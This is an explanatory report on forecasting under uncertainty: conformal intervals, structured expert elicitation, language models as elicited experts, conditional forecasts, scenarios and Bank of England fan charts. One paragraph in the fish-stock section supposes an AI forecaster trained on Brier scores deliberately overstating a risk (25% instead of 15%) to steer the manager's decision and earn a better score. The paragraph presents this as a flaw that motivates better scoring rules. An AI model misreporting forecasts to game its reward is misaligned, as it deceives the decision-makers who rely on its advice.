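Here α is the long-run miss rate the forecaster wants, α(t) is the miss rate used to build the interval in year t, and err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts.

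With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a starting level of α(t) = 0.1, a miss lowers the level to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, and a hit raises it to 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.105. After a miss, next year's interval for the fish stock uses the largest of the 19 errors (20 × 0.945 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19). After a hit, it still uses the 18th smallest. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the level can hold steady only if about one forecast in ten misses.

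Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the share of misses over T forecasts differs from α by at most (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT), where α(1) is the starting level. With the numbers above, this bound is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. Guaranteeing coverage within ten percentage points of the target therefore takes 190 observations, which is 190 years of annual data or about nine months of daily share prices.

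The 190-year figure is somewhat too pessimistic. A miss rate can't fall more than ten points below 10%, so only an excess of misses needs a guarantee, and *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) gives a tighter bound on that excess. Each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. The level starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.05, because at zero or less the interval is unbounded and can't miss. Misses can therefore exceed a tenth of the forecasts by at most three, so after 30 years there can be at most six misses, or 20%. Thirty years is much shorter than 190, but it is still longer than most managers will be in the job.

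### Unbounded intervals

Under both bounds, an unbounded interval counts as a hit, and such intervals can be common with annual data. In the example, a second miss in a row lowers the level from 0.055 to 0.01. The next interval would then require the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval is unbounded. Each unbounded interval counts as a hit toward the promised coverage and raises the level by 0.005, but gives the manager no information. If the record always holds the 19 most recent errors, the intervals stay unbounded for eight years, until the level returns to 0.05, the lowest level that gives a finite interval.

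A better rule can't fully avoid this problem. Fang proves that if conditions can shift without warning or limit, no method can issue bounded intervals and guarantee the coverage of every one, because a large enough shift can put the outcome outside an interval that has already been set. Fang therefore aims to keep the probability of a miss, averaged over all forecasts to date, below the target at all times. With a 10% target, any method with this guarantee must almost always begin with nine unbounded intervals, because a near-certain miss on any of the first nine forecasts would push the average above 10%.

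Good long-run coverage is also weak evidence that the intervals are useful. A forecaster who repeatedly issues nine unbounded intervals and then one extremely narrow one will reach 90% coverage without looking at any data. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, make the general point that correct average coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. An adviser should therefore report how wide the intervals were along with how often they missed.

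### Shocks and late outcomes

Liang and colleagues propose a method for series that change abruptly. It checks for breaks and updates the set of past errors when it detects one. In the setting they study, which assumes independent observations, its total deviation from the target coverage is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest any method can achieve. It still needs observations from after a break before it can adjust.

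The Bank of England's inflation forecasts show how far a shock can exceed past errors. The Bank's one-year forecasts had a typical error of 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19, so the largest error among twenty such forecasts could be at most 2.7 points. In late 2022, the forecast missed by 8.2 points. Any finite interval built from the earlier errors would have missed that outcome, whether or not the method was adaptive.

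Forecasters also have to wait for outcomes. Suppose the scientists issue a five-year forecast of the fish stock every year, starting in 2026. They can't score the first one until 2031, so they will issue four more before they know whether it missed. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) describes an adaptive method for forecasts several steps ahead, which uses each error once it is known and estimates the next one. This is possible because the errors of overlapping forecasts are correlated. One bad winter in 2030 could make all five forecasts miss, and the scientists would then see the misses in consecutive years.

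A large step size γ lets the intervals adapt quickly but makes them swing between too wide and too narrow, while a small γ leaves them almost fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift, so the forecaster doesn't need to know that size in advance.

### Share prices, sales and electricity

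Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of share prices, aiming for 90% coverage. They show results for four of the twelve shares they examined, chosen because fixed-level intervals clearly failed on them. The fixed-level intervals failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if misses occurred at random 10% of the time, and they did well on all twelve shares. But these figures are averages over two-year windows, which could hide a run of misses in the first weeks of a crisis.

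On calmer data, simpler methods can be enough. Sabashvili compared eight ways of making 90% intervals for more than 3,000 series of monthly sales, up to 12 months ahead. Five reached 90% coverage, including the adaptive method and the ordinary bell-curve intervals that come with the forecasting model. Two of the three that fell short were designed specifically for time series. The best balance of coverage and width came from a form of split conformal prediction that measures errors separately for each number of months ahead and keeps updating its record of those errors.

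In Opoku and Banahene's study of hourly electricity demand, adaptive intervals had roughly the right coverage overall, but this average hid failures at particular hours. Coverage at each hour of the day differed from the 90% target by an average of 5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the forecasting model, while chance alone would explain about 1.2 points. Giving more weight to past errors from the same hour reduced the average gap to between 1.7 and 3.2 points.

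These series offer hundreds or thousands of outcomes to learn from. Some ecological forecasts do too, such as those of daily lake temperatures in the NEON challenge, where forecasters could use past errors to widen ranges that were too narrow. A fish stock assessed once a year is a much harder case because it provides far fewer outcomes.

### When the model influences its own test cases

In biomolecular design, a model suggests which molecules a laboratory should make next. It picks those with the best predicted properties, which tend to be the ones it overrates, so its errors are likely to be larger on them than on earlier molecules. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) call this feedback covariate shift, because the model uses the old data to choose the new molecules. The laboratory knows the selection rule, so it can calculate the weights that correct for it.

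Mahrous and Di Pietro stress that this correction handles only a change in which cases come up. It requires the relation between a molecule and its properties to stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a protein, which behaves the same way regardless of why it was made, but a fishing fleet may behave differently once its crews have read the forecast.

Their own result covers forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. They consider a model that its developers keep retraining on the data its use produces, until retraining no longer changes it. They ask whether intervals can be valid at that point, called the performative equilibrium. The answer depends on L, an upper bound on how much the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.

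Suppose a lender that expects a default rate of θ acts in a way that produces a default rate of 4% + 0.9θ, so L is 0.9. The forecast and the outcome agree at 40%. If the constant is 5% instead of 4%, they agree at 50%, so a one-point difference in the underlying conditions becomes a ten-point difference at equilibrium. In general, the difference grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, the data needed for a given accuracy grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9.

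Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the stated coverage and informative intervals in every such environment, however much data it has. Weakening the forecast's influence on decisions might solve this problem. The result concerns the worst case, so intervals could still work in a particular market with L above 1.

In a simulation of strategic behaviour by applicants in a real credit dataset, intervals based on historical errors fell well below 90% coverage as the manipulation got stronger. Retraining and using fresh errors kept coverage close to the target but widened the intervals. This remedy needs many rounds of new data. A fishery provides one round a year, its conditions may change before it reaches any equilibrium, and nobody knows its L.

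Probabilities may be more robust than intervals here. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2025 proof by Perdomo that forecasters can keep probabilities calibrated across many subgroups even when the forecasts affect the outcomes, whatever the value of L. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) instead proposes sets designed to cover the outcome of whichever decision they lead to. For the fish stock, the interval would be designed to cover next year's tonnage under the quota the manager sets after seeing it.

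### Deciding with an interval

Hullman and colleagues argue that even a valid prediction set is hard to use because it doesn't show which outcomes inside it are more likely. People with a calibrated probability and no better information of their own can calculate the average payoff of each option and pick the best. A set and its coverage rate don't determine those averages.

In the fish stock example, the manager wants to know the chance of the stock falling below 100,000 tonnes, but the 90% interval of 90,000 to 150,000 tonnes isn't enough to determine it. If the 90% is spread evenly over the interval and the remaining 10% is split equally between the two sides, the chance is 20%. If the errors follow a bell curve, it is about 14%.

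Suppose the manager can promise buyers a fixed delivery, a choice that does not affect the stock. The promise earns £10 million if the stock stays above the limit and loses £14 million if it doesn't, while selling without a promise earns £6 million either way. The promise earns more on average only if the chance of the stock falling below the limit is under about 17%. The manager should make the promise if that chance is 14% but not if it is 20%, and the interval isn't enough to determine which decision is right.

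Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) had offered a reply a month earlier in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result. But some people want a result they can count on with, say, 90% probability. If such a person knows only the set and its coverage, they prove that the best rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. The interval includes stocks below 100,000 tonnes, so a manager who follows this rule refuses the promise and needs no probabilities. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) extends the approach to average losses, though still under the worst distribution that the coverage allows.

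Hullman and colleagues accept this result but doubt that so much caution suits every decision. The reply is also limited because the best set depends on the user's payoffs, so an adviser who doesn't know what the manager stands to lose can't choose it. The promise to buyers fails only if the stock is too low, so the manager would do better with a one-sided interval, where the whole 10% risk of a miss is that the stock falls below the lower end. That lower end would probably be above 90,000 tonnes and might be above the limit.

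Kiyani and colleagues note that conformal methods can also produce whole distributions. For the fish stock, the scientists could start by counting how many of the 19 past forecasts were more than 20,000 tonnes too high. That count is a more direct answer to the manager's question than the interval, and they can get it from the same record if it shows whether each forecast was too high or too low.

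### What the width mixes together

The 30,000 tonnes on either side of the estimate combine irreducible uncertainty, such as the chance survival of young fish, with reducible (epistemic) uncertainty from a poor survey or a badly chosen model. The "true" stock in each past year is also an estimate, and its errors add to the width. Two fisheries could therefore have identical intervals, one because the fish are unpredictable and the other because the survey was inadequate. Hullman and colleagues note that decision-makers cannot estimate the epistemic part from this kind of calibration.

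Opoku and Banahene discovered by accident how much of an interval's width can be reducible. In an earlier paper, they had reported that their new method's intervals were 28% narrower than the adaptive method's for household electricity demand and 42% narrower for hourly temperature. But they had centred their own intervals on the previous hour's value and the adaptive method's on the value 24 hours earlier. When both methods used the same forecast, the difference was 0% for electricity and about 1% for temperature. Almost all of the improvement had come from the better forecast, so a large part of the original width was reducible.

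Scientists can run the same test on a fish stock by refitting the model with and without a survey and comparing the errors for the same years. If the 18th smallest error falls from 30,000 to 20,000 tonnes when the survey is included, at least that much of the interval's width was reducible. If it stays at 30,000, the survey adds little, but a different survey or a better model might still reduce the error.

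## Structured expert judgement where data run out

Conformal intervals need a record of past errors, and some decisions have to be made before one exists. By the early 2010s, the US government had spent more than $150 million on keeping two Asian fish, bighead carp and silver carp, out of the Great Lakes. Cutting the lakes off from the Mississippi basin, where the carp already lived, would have cost an estimated $4 to $10 billion. Whether that was worth paying depended on what the carp would do once established. They had never established a population in any of the lakes, and releasing them to find out wasn't an option.

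When data run out, agencies often turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts. Agencies ask for ranges because a best guess doesn't show how bad things could get. European and American nuclear regulators used the procedure in the 1990s, and volcanologists relied on it during the long eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995.

### Eleven experts on Lake Erie

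Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues, in *Use of structured expert judgment to forecast invasions*, asked eleven specialists what would happen if the carp settled in Lake Erie. They first framed each quantity so that all eleven would answer the same question. One quantity was the peak biomass of bighead carp in the lake, in tonnes per square kilometre, assuming the species became established.

The experts then gave three numbers for each quantity. They judged that the true value had a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The first and last numbers bound a 90% interval. Interviews typically took four hours. One interviewer questioned the expert and another wrote down the expert's reasons.

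The experts also answered 20 seed questions, whose true answers they did not know but the researchers knew or expected to learn soon. One was about the biomass of yellow perch in the lake in 2011, which the agencies published only after the interviews. The true answers to 15 of the questions eventually became available.

### Scoring an expert

The researchers scored these answers with the classical model, Roger Cooke's method for testing experts and combining their judgements. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth on only 5 of 10 seed questions. If the questions are independent, a calibrated expert would do that badly or worse about 0.16% of the time, so this expert is almost certainly overconfident.

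Cooke's calibration score uses more detail. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p is the expected share for a band and s is the share observed over N seed questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four bands

The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large. Analysts read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, an expert with one outcome below the interval, one above it and four in each middle band scores 0.83. An expert with three outcomes below the interval, two above it, two in one middle band and three in the other scores about 0.014. This is more than 0.16% because the test covers every kind of mismatch, including too many outcomes in the lower half. If all five misses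 are above the interval, the score falls to about 0.0006.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score. The analyst sets a background range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value, then calculates the share r of that range covered by each band. The information score is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the bands, where p is the probability assigned to each band, averaged over the questions. On a background range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 50 scores 0.86, and one who answers 25, 30 and 40 scores 1.46. The true value affects this score only if it widens the background range.

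An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

Nine of the eleven carp experts had calibration scores above 0.05, which is unusually good. Calibration scores ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76, while information scores varied by a factor of less than three, so the experts' weights depended almost entirely on calibration. The best-calibrated expert received all the weight, as happens in about a third of applications. Another expert had a slightly higher product of the two scores, 0.68 against 0.65 (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014, *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*). But the cut-off applies only to calibration, so lowering it to include that expert would have admitted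 three others. The five together scored 0.36.

### What the experts expected

The choice of weights changed the forecast. The top expert's median for the peak biomass of bighead carp was 8.9 tonnes per square kilometre, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 25.9. With equal weights, the median was 2.5 and the interval ran from nearly 0 to 17.

Both methods predicted only small effects on four native fish. Six experts expected a decline in gizzard shad, which eat similar food to the carp, and five expected little change. Their recorded reasons show that they disagreed about whether food would become scarce and how strongly the two fish would compete for it. Knowing the source of the disagreement is more useful than an average, because researchers can investigate the food supply before any carp arrive.

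The way analysts average experts' forecasts can hide a disagreement. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast that runs from about 0 to 11, with most of the probability near the two ends.

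### IDEA and SHELF

Two other well-known procedures emphasize discussion more. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts first answer privately, then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them and privately revise their own. The analyst usually takes a plain average. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator helps the group agree on one distribution, meant to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. IDEA is cheap to run by email and keeps disagreement visible. SHELF produces a single distribution supported by an argument, but depends more on the facilitator. Neither requires seed questions, although analysts can add them to IDEA.

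### How often the ranges contain the truth

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Participants forecast quantities such as starfish density and water temperature, and the researchers later checked 13 of the forecasts against monitoring data. Before discussion, the 80% intervals of the typical individual and the typical group both contained 69% of the outcomes. After discussion, the typical group's intervals contained 77%.

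That improvement amounts to one more question out of 13, and there was no control group that revised its answers without discussion. But discussion did fix some misunderstandings. One participant had forecast 60 starfish per survey tow, apparently after confusing starfish density with coral cover, and revised it to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Participants' years of experience and self-rated expertise didn't predict how well they did, and their peers had not recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated among them. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished. An organisation that picks one adviser by reputation is therefore taking an unnecessary risk.

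Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi report that about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 classical model studies failed the calibration test at the 5% level. If all the experts had been calibrated and the seed questions independent, only about 5% would be expected to fail.

However, seed questions often aren't independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that one unexpected event can push many answers the same way and make a calibrated expert fail. In simulations, the standard test rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts. In three real studies, the baseline estimates implied that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 (on the scale Calleo uses), no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent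 ones.

The three-quarters figure therefore probably exaggerates how many experts are miscalibrated, though nobody has recalculated it for all 49 studies. The reef results still suggest some overconfidence. Lake Erie's 15 seed questions were mostly about one lake in one year, so they too may provide less evidence than 15 independent questions would.

### Whether performance weights help

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a comparison in which they did better in 44 of 45 studies, but notes that success was measured by the same product of calibration and information scores that determined the weights.

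A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the forecasts on others. Researchers have done this in different ways:

| Analysis | How it split the seed questions | Studies in which performance weights won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen (2008) | Left out one question at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2013) | Used every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| Cooke and colleagues (2020) | Set weights on 80%, tested on 20% | 42 of 49 |

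Cooke objects that Clemen's method is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, and the method then tests the combined forecast on that same question. The objection is sound, since removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. But the 80% split also has a weakness, because with ten seed questions it leaves only two for each test. In one study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights ranged from zero to the full weight depending on the split. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests validate the method but not the particular weights used in a study.

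In the 49 studies, performance weights made the forecasts more informative, while the average calibration score on the test questions fell from 0.54 to 0.43. (A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.) When Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the classical model to the reef data in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), the best performance weights similarly gave narrower ranges than equal weights, with little difference in calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse.

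Performance weights therefore seem worth the effort when narrower ranges would change a decision. Someone who mainly fears an outcome outside the range loses little by using equal weights, as long as the analyst averages the experts' probabilities rather than the end points of their ranges. On the reef, averaging end points gave 90% intervals that contained 77% of outcomes, compared with 85% for averaging probabilities.

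### Asking language models for ranges

A language model can answer hundreds of such questions in minutes, so researchers have begun to test models as substitutes for experts. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning effort widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage.

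The wording of the questions may explain part of the failure. At least some asked for a "95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as a survey's sampling error instead of its own uncertainty. But in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found the same problem with rough numerical estimates; models' 99% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time on average.

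Models did better on forecasts. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search an archive of earlier news. The 90% intervals of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of the outcomes, and those of the worst contained 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, so the strongest models of late 2026 may come closer to 90% coverage.

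Other researchers ask language models for the prior distributions that a statistical analysis starts from. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), three models suggested both cautious and more confident priors, and the confident ones were often worse.

Combining several people's judgements can solve this problem, but combining several models helps less if their errors are correlated. If n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models, and even a thousand are equivalent to only about 2.

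The true correlation is poorly known. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) measures it and reports no earlier study that did. Hobor and colleagues' results suggest that it can be high. On questions about American health, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the models share, so agreement between models that learned from much the same text is weak evidence.

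### Seed questions for an AI adviser

Researchers can also test language models with seed questions, provided the answers appeared after the training data ended, and they can ask a model far more questions than a human expert would tolerate. An AI adviser on fisheries could forecast the next survey results every year, and its developers could publish how often the results fell within its forecast ranges.

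They could also use the results to correct the ranges. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, using 30% of the answers to set the width of the ranges for the rest. This brought coverage close to 95% for most models. But the questions used for the correction came from the same datasets as the others, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work on an unfamiliar subject.

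An adviser can also copy the practice of writing down reasons and showing disagreement. On gizzard shad, it could report that six experts expected a decline and five did not, and that they disagreed about the food supply. If it consults several models, it should show each model's range and how correlated their errors were on the seed questions.

No seed question in the Lake Erie study could test the most important assumption, that the carp were unlikely to push native fish populations beyond their past range. Many experts relied on it when they based their 90% intervals for native fish on how much those populations had varied before. An expert who reasons this way will do well on seed questions about a lake without carp, but could be badly wrong if the carp change how the lake works. Earlier assessments, based mostly on rivers the carp had already invaded, had predicted a large impact.

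Questions about past invasions of other lakes would have been a closer test, if unpublished results existed, but those lakes differ from Lake Erie. The real forecasts all assume that the carp become established, so nobody can score them unless that happens. An adviser can report the experts' record in ordinary years, and state separately that the forecast assumes the native fish will keep varying as they did before.

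## Conditional forecasts and scenarios

The Lake Erie experts had to say only what would follow if the carp established themselves, not whether they would. Their answers were conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if a given event occurs or someone takes a given action. Forecasters of epidemics, economies and fisheries have another reason to make conditional forecasts, because people act on what they read. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the outcome it is about, and for some performative forecasts no single probability can be correct.

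### An outbreak that no single probability fits

Let F be the published probability of an outbreak, and let g(F) be the probability of an outbreak once the forecaster has published F. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct if

F = g(F)

In their simplified example, officials order social distancing if the forecast is above 50%. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so g(F) is 0 for every forecast above 50% and 1 for every other forecast. Since g(F) is always 0 or 1, only a forecast of 0% or 100% could be correct. But neither is, because a forecast of 0% lets the outbreak happen and a forecast of 100% prevents it.

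The forecaster can solve the problem by publishing a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials then order distancing, no outbreak follows, and both forecasts are correct.

The paradox depends on the sudden switch at 50%. Suppose instead that the chance of officials acting always equals the forecast, so that g(F) = 1 − F. A forecast of 50% is then correct. In general, if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome's probability, at least one correct forecast exists. But the 50% forecast would be nearly useless to the officials because, unlike the two conditional forecasts, it does not show that distancing works.

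Forecasters can also avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Johannes Bracher and colleagues used horizons so short that new public health measures would barely affect the outcome. Such short-range forecasts don't help someone deciding on those measures.

### When conditioning on the action works

Conditioning on the action solves the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing the forecaster has left out influences both the action and the outcome. Anyone who knows the action then learns nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how the variables affect one another, a correct conditional forecast is sure to exist if and only if this is true.

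The first requirement fails if people read an alarming forecast and stay at home without an order. The chance of an outbreak "without distancing" then depends on how alarming the forecast was. The forecaster might fix this by conditioning on how much people mix instead of on whether there is an official order.

A fixed number for the chance of an outbreak "with distancing" fails if officials have hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. If they order distancing despite a low forecast, the reports were probably bad, whereas if they order it after a high forecast, the reports may have been fine. If distancing only reduces the risk, an outbreak is more likely in the first case than in the second, so no single number is right for both.

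*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank facing two kinds of feedback. The bank charges higher interest rates to customers its model rates as risky, and the higher rates make them more likely to default. Forecasting default separately for each interest rate could address this. But customers may also change their payment patterns to get a safer rating, and the patterns the model learned from old records then stop predicting default. Conditioning on the interest rate doesn't fix this second problem.

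### Two forecasts for the fish stock

An AI system advising the fishery manager could give these two forecasts for next year:

| | Expected stock | Chance of falling below 100,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Catches unchanged | 120,000 tonnes | about 15% |
| Catches cut | 130,000 tonnes | about 5% |

The cut reduces the risk from 15% to 5%. If staying above the limit is the manager's only reason to cut, the cut is worth making when falling below the limit would do more than ten times as much harm as the cut. If the system instead gave a single forecast, and assigned equal probability to the manager cutting or not, it would put the risk at 10%, which is wrong for either choice and hides the effect of the cut.

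"Catches cut" must mean that the manager lowers the quota, not that boats happen to land less. Low landings can be a sign that fish are scarce, and would then be associated with a higher risk. The forecasts could also fail in the ways described above. Crews who read that a cut is likely might fish harder before it starts, and crews who learn that the model relies on their catch reports might change what they report.

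Scoring is also difficult because the manager makes only one choice, so only one of the two forecasts can be tested. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, if catches stay the same, and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, if the manager cuts them. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster benefits from a cut. Suppose the manager will cut catches only if the forecast risk without a cut is above 20%. The forecaster can then report 25% instead of 15% to get the cut and a better expected score, and the exaggerated forecast will never be tested. An AI system trained to minimise its Brier score could learn to do this if its training rewarded the effects of its own advice.

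Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this way, even when conditioning on the action makes a correct forecast possible. One of their solutions rewards the forecaster for how well things turn out for the decision-maker and adds a suitably scaled proper score. Another directly estimates the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. If two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, follow the same forecast F, the product (F − y₁)(F − y₂) equals that squared gap on average. But in a fishery or an economy, the same forecast is rarely followed by two independent outcomes.

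### Choosing without a probability

Conditional forecasts still need a probability for the outcome of each action, and sometimes nobody can defend one. For example, experts might disagree about whether a fish stock would recover after falling below 100,000 tonnes. An adviser can then describe several scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future, without saying how likely each is. The fishery manager can look for a choice that does tolerably well in all of them.

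Suppose the manager has three options, with these profits over ten years:

| | A depleted stock recovers | A depleted stock does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Keep catches unchanged | £100 million | £20 million |
| Cut now | £80 million | £70 million |
| Cut only if the March survey is poor | £95 million | £60 million |

Waiting for the survey is never more than £10 million worse than the best option, though it is not the best option in either future. Cutting now can be £20 million worse than the best option, and keeping catches unchanged can be £50 million worse. Economists call these shortfalls regrets, and a manager who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would wait for the survey.

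Robust decision making applies this idea to models with many uncertain inputs. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert et al., 2024) contrasts it with the usual practice of agreeing on a prediction and then choosing the best response. The analysts start with a proposed policy and simulate it under many combinations of assumptions. They note the runs in which the policy misses its goals, then use an algorithm to find the few factors that best separate these runs from the successful ones. Those factors define the scenarios, which describe the conditions under which the policy fails. The analysts can then change the policy and test it again. If they use probabilities at all, they usually add them at the end, when someone is ready to choose a policy.

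The United States Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to find ways to make Colorado River water supplies less vulnerable. Costa Rica used it to evaluate its commitments under the Paris climate agreement. Flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands have used a related method, in which planners identify the point at which a plan would stop working. For example, a coastal defence might fail once the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. Planners then ask how soon that could happen and how long they would need to build something else.

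These methods don't remove the need for judgement about what is likely. Suppose the analyst adds a third future to the fishery example, in which a depleted stock does not recover and the March survey fails to detect the decline. In that future, waiting for the survey would earn £20 million, £50 million less than cutting now, so cutting now would have the smallest maximum regret. The analyst has to judge whether that future is likely enough to include. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

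### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has tried most of these ways of describing the future. For about three decades, its forecasts of inflation and growth centred on a single path, surrounded in a fan chart by shaded bands that were wider for later dates. In the current version of the chart, the darkest band should contain the outcome 30% of the time. Each of the next two pairs of bands adds another 30%, leaving a 10% chance of an outcome outside the fan.

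The central path is itself a conditional forecast, because it assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. The forecast depends on interest rates, which the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee sets partly in response to the forecast, creating a loop like the one in the epidemic example. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) complains that readers had to work backwards from the forecast to guess what the committee would do. The market path has also been a poor guide to actual rates, so the published forecast often assumed a policy that never happened.

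After large errors in its inflation forecasts in 2021–23, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and he reported in April 2024. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he found that fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention, and he recommended eliminating them. He also recommended regular alternative scenarios and less emphasis on the central forecast. The Bank accepted all twelve recommendations.

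MNI's *BOE Needs Scenario Rate Paths* reported widespread opposition among economists to losing the fan charts, including from one who supported scenarios but saw no reason to choose between them and fan charts. The Bank's record gave the critics some support. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the fan charts for inflation had been relatively well calibrated, though those for growth less so.

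The Bank of England compromised, announcing that it would keep its central forecast and, "for now", its fan charts (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*). The width of the fans would depend only on past forecast errors. The committee had previously also tilted the fans towards the side where it saw more risk, but it would now describe that balance in words.

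This change makes the fan easier to check, but the fan can now contradict the committee's own view. In July 2026 the committee judged that inflation was more likely to be above its central forecast than below it, but its fan did not show this. Anyone who read a probability off the chart got a number based on past errors rather than the committee's opinion.

### Three scenarios and no central forecast

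War in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in early 2026. In April the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* contained three scenarios, none of them central. The Bank explained that the length and severity of the conflict and the economy's response were highly uncertain. The scenarios differed in the path of energy prices and in the strength of "second-round effects", meaning further rises in prices and wages as firms and workers respond to higher inflation.

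| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price at its peak, per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end of the scenario | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

All three scenarios assumed the same path for interest rates. In Scenario C, inflation peaked at more than 6%, but simple policy rules suggested that interest rates would then need to be much higher than assumed. The forecast peak therefore applied only if energy prices soared and the committee did not respond as those rules suggest. The committee voted 8–1 to keep its rate at 3.75%.

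The only recent precedent was May 2020, when the Bank replaced its central forecast with one illustrative scenario for the pandemic. Taylor points out that this scenario was still the committee's best guess, whereas none of the three in April 2026 was. He welcomes scenarios but argues that they can't replace a central forecast, because each one departs from some baseline. He adds that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". If the Bank doesn't state a central view, markets and commentators will supply one.

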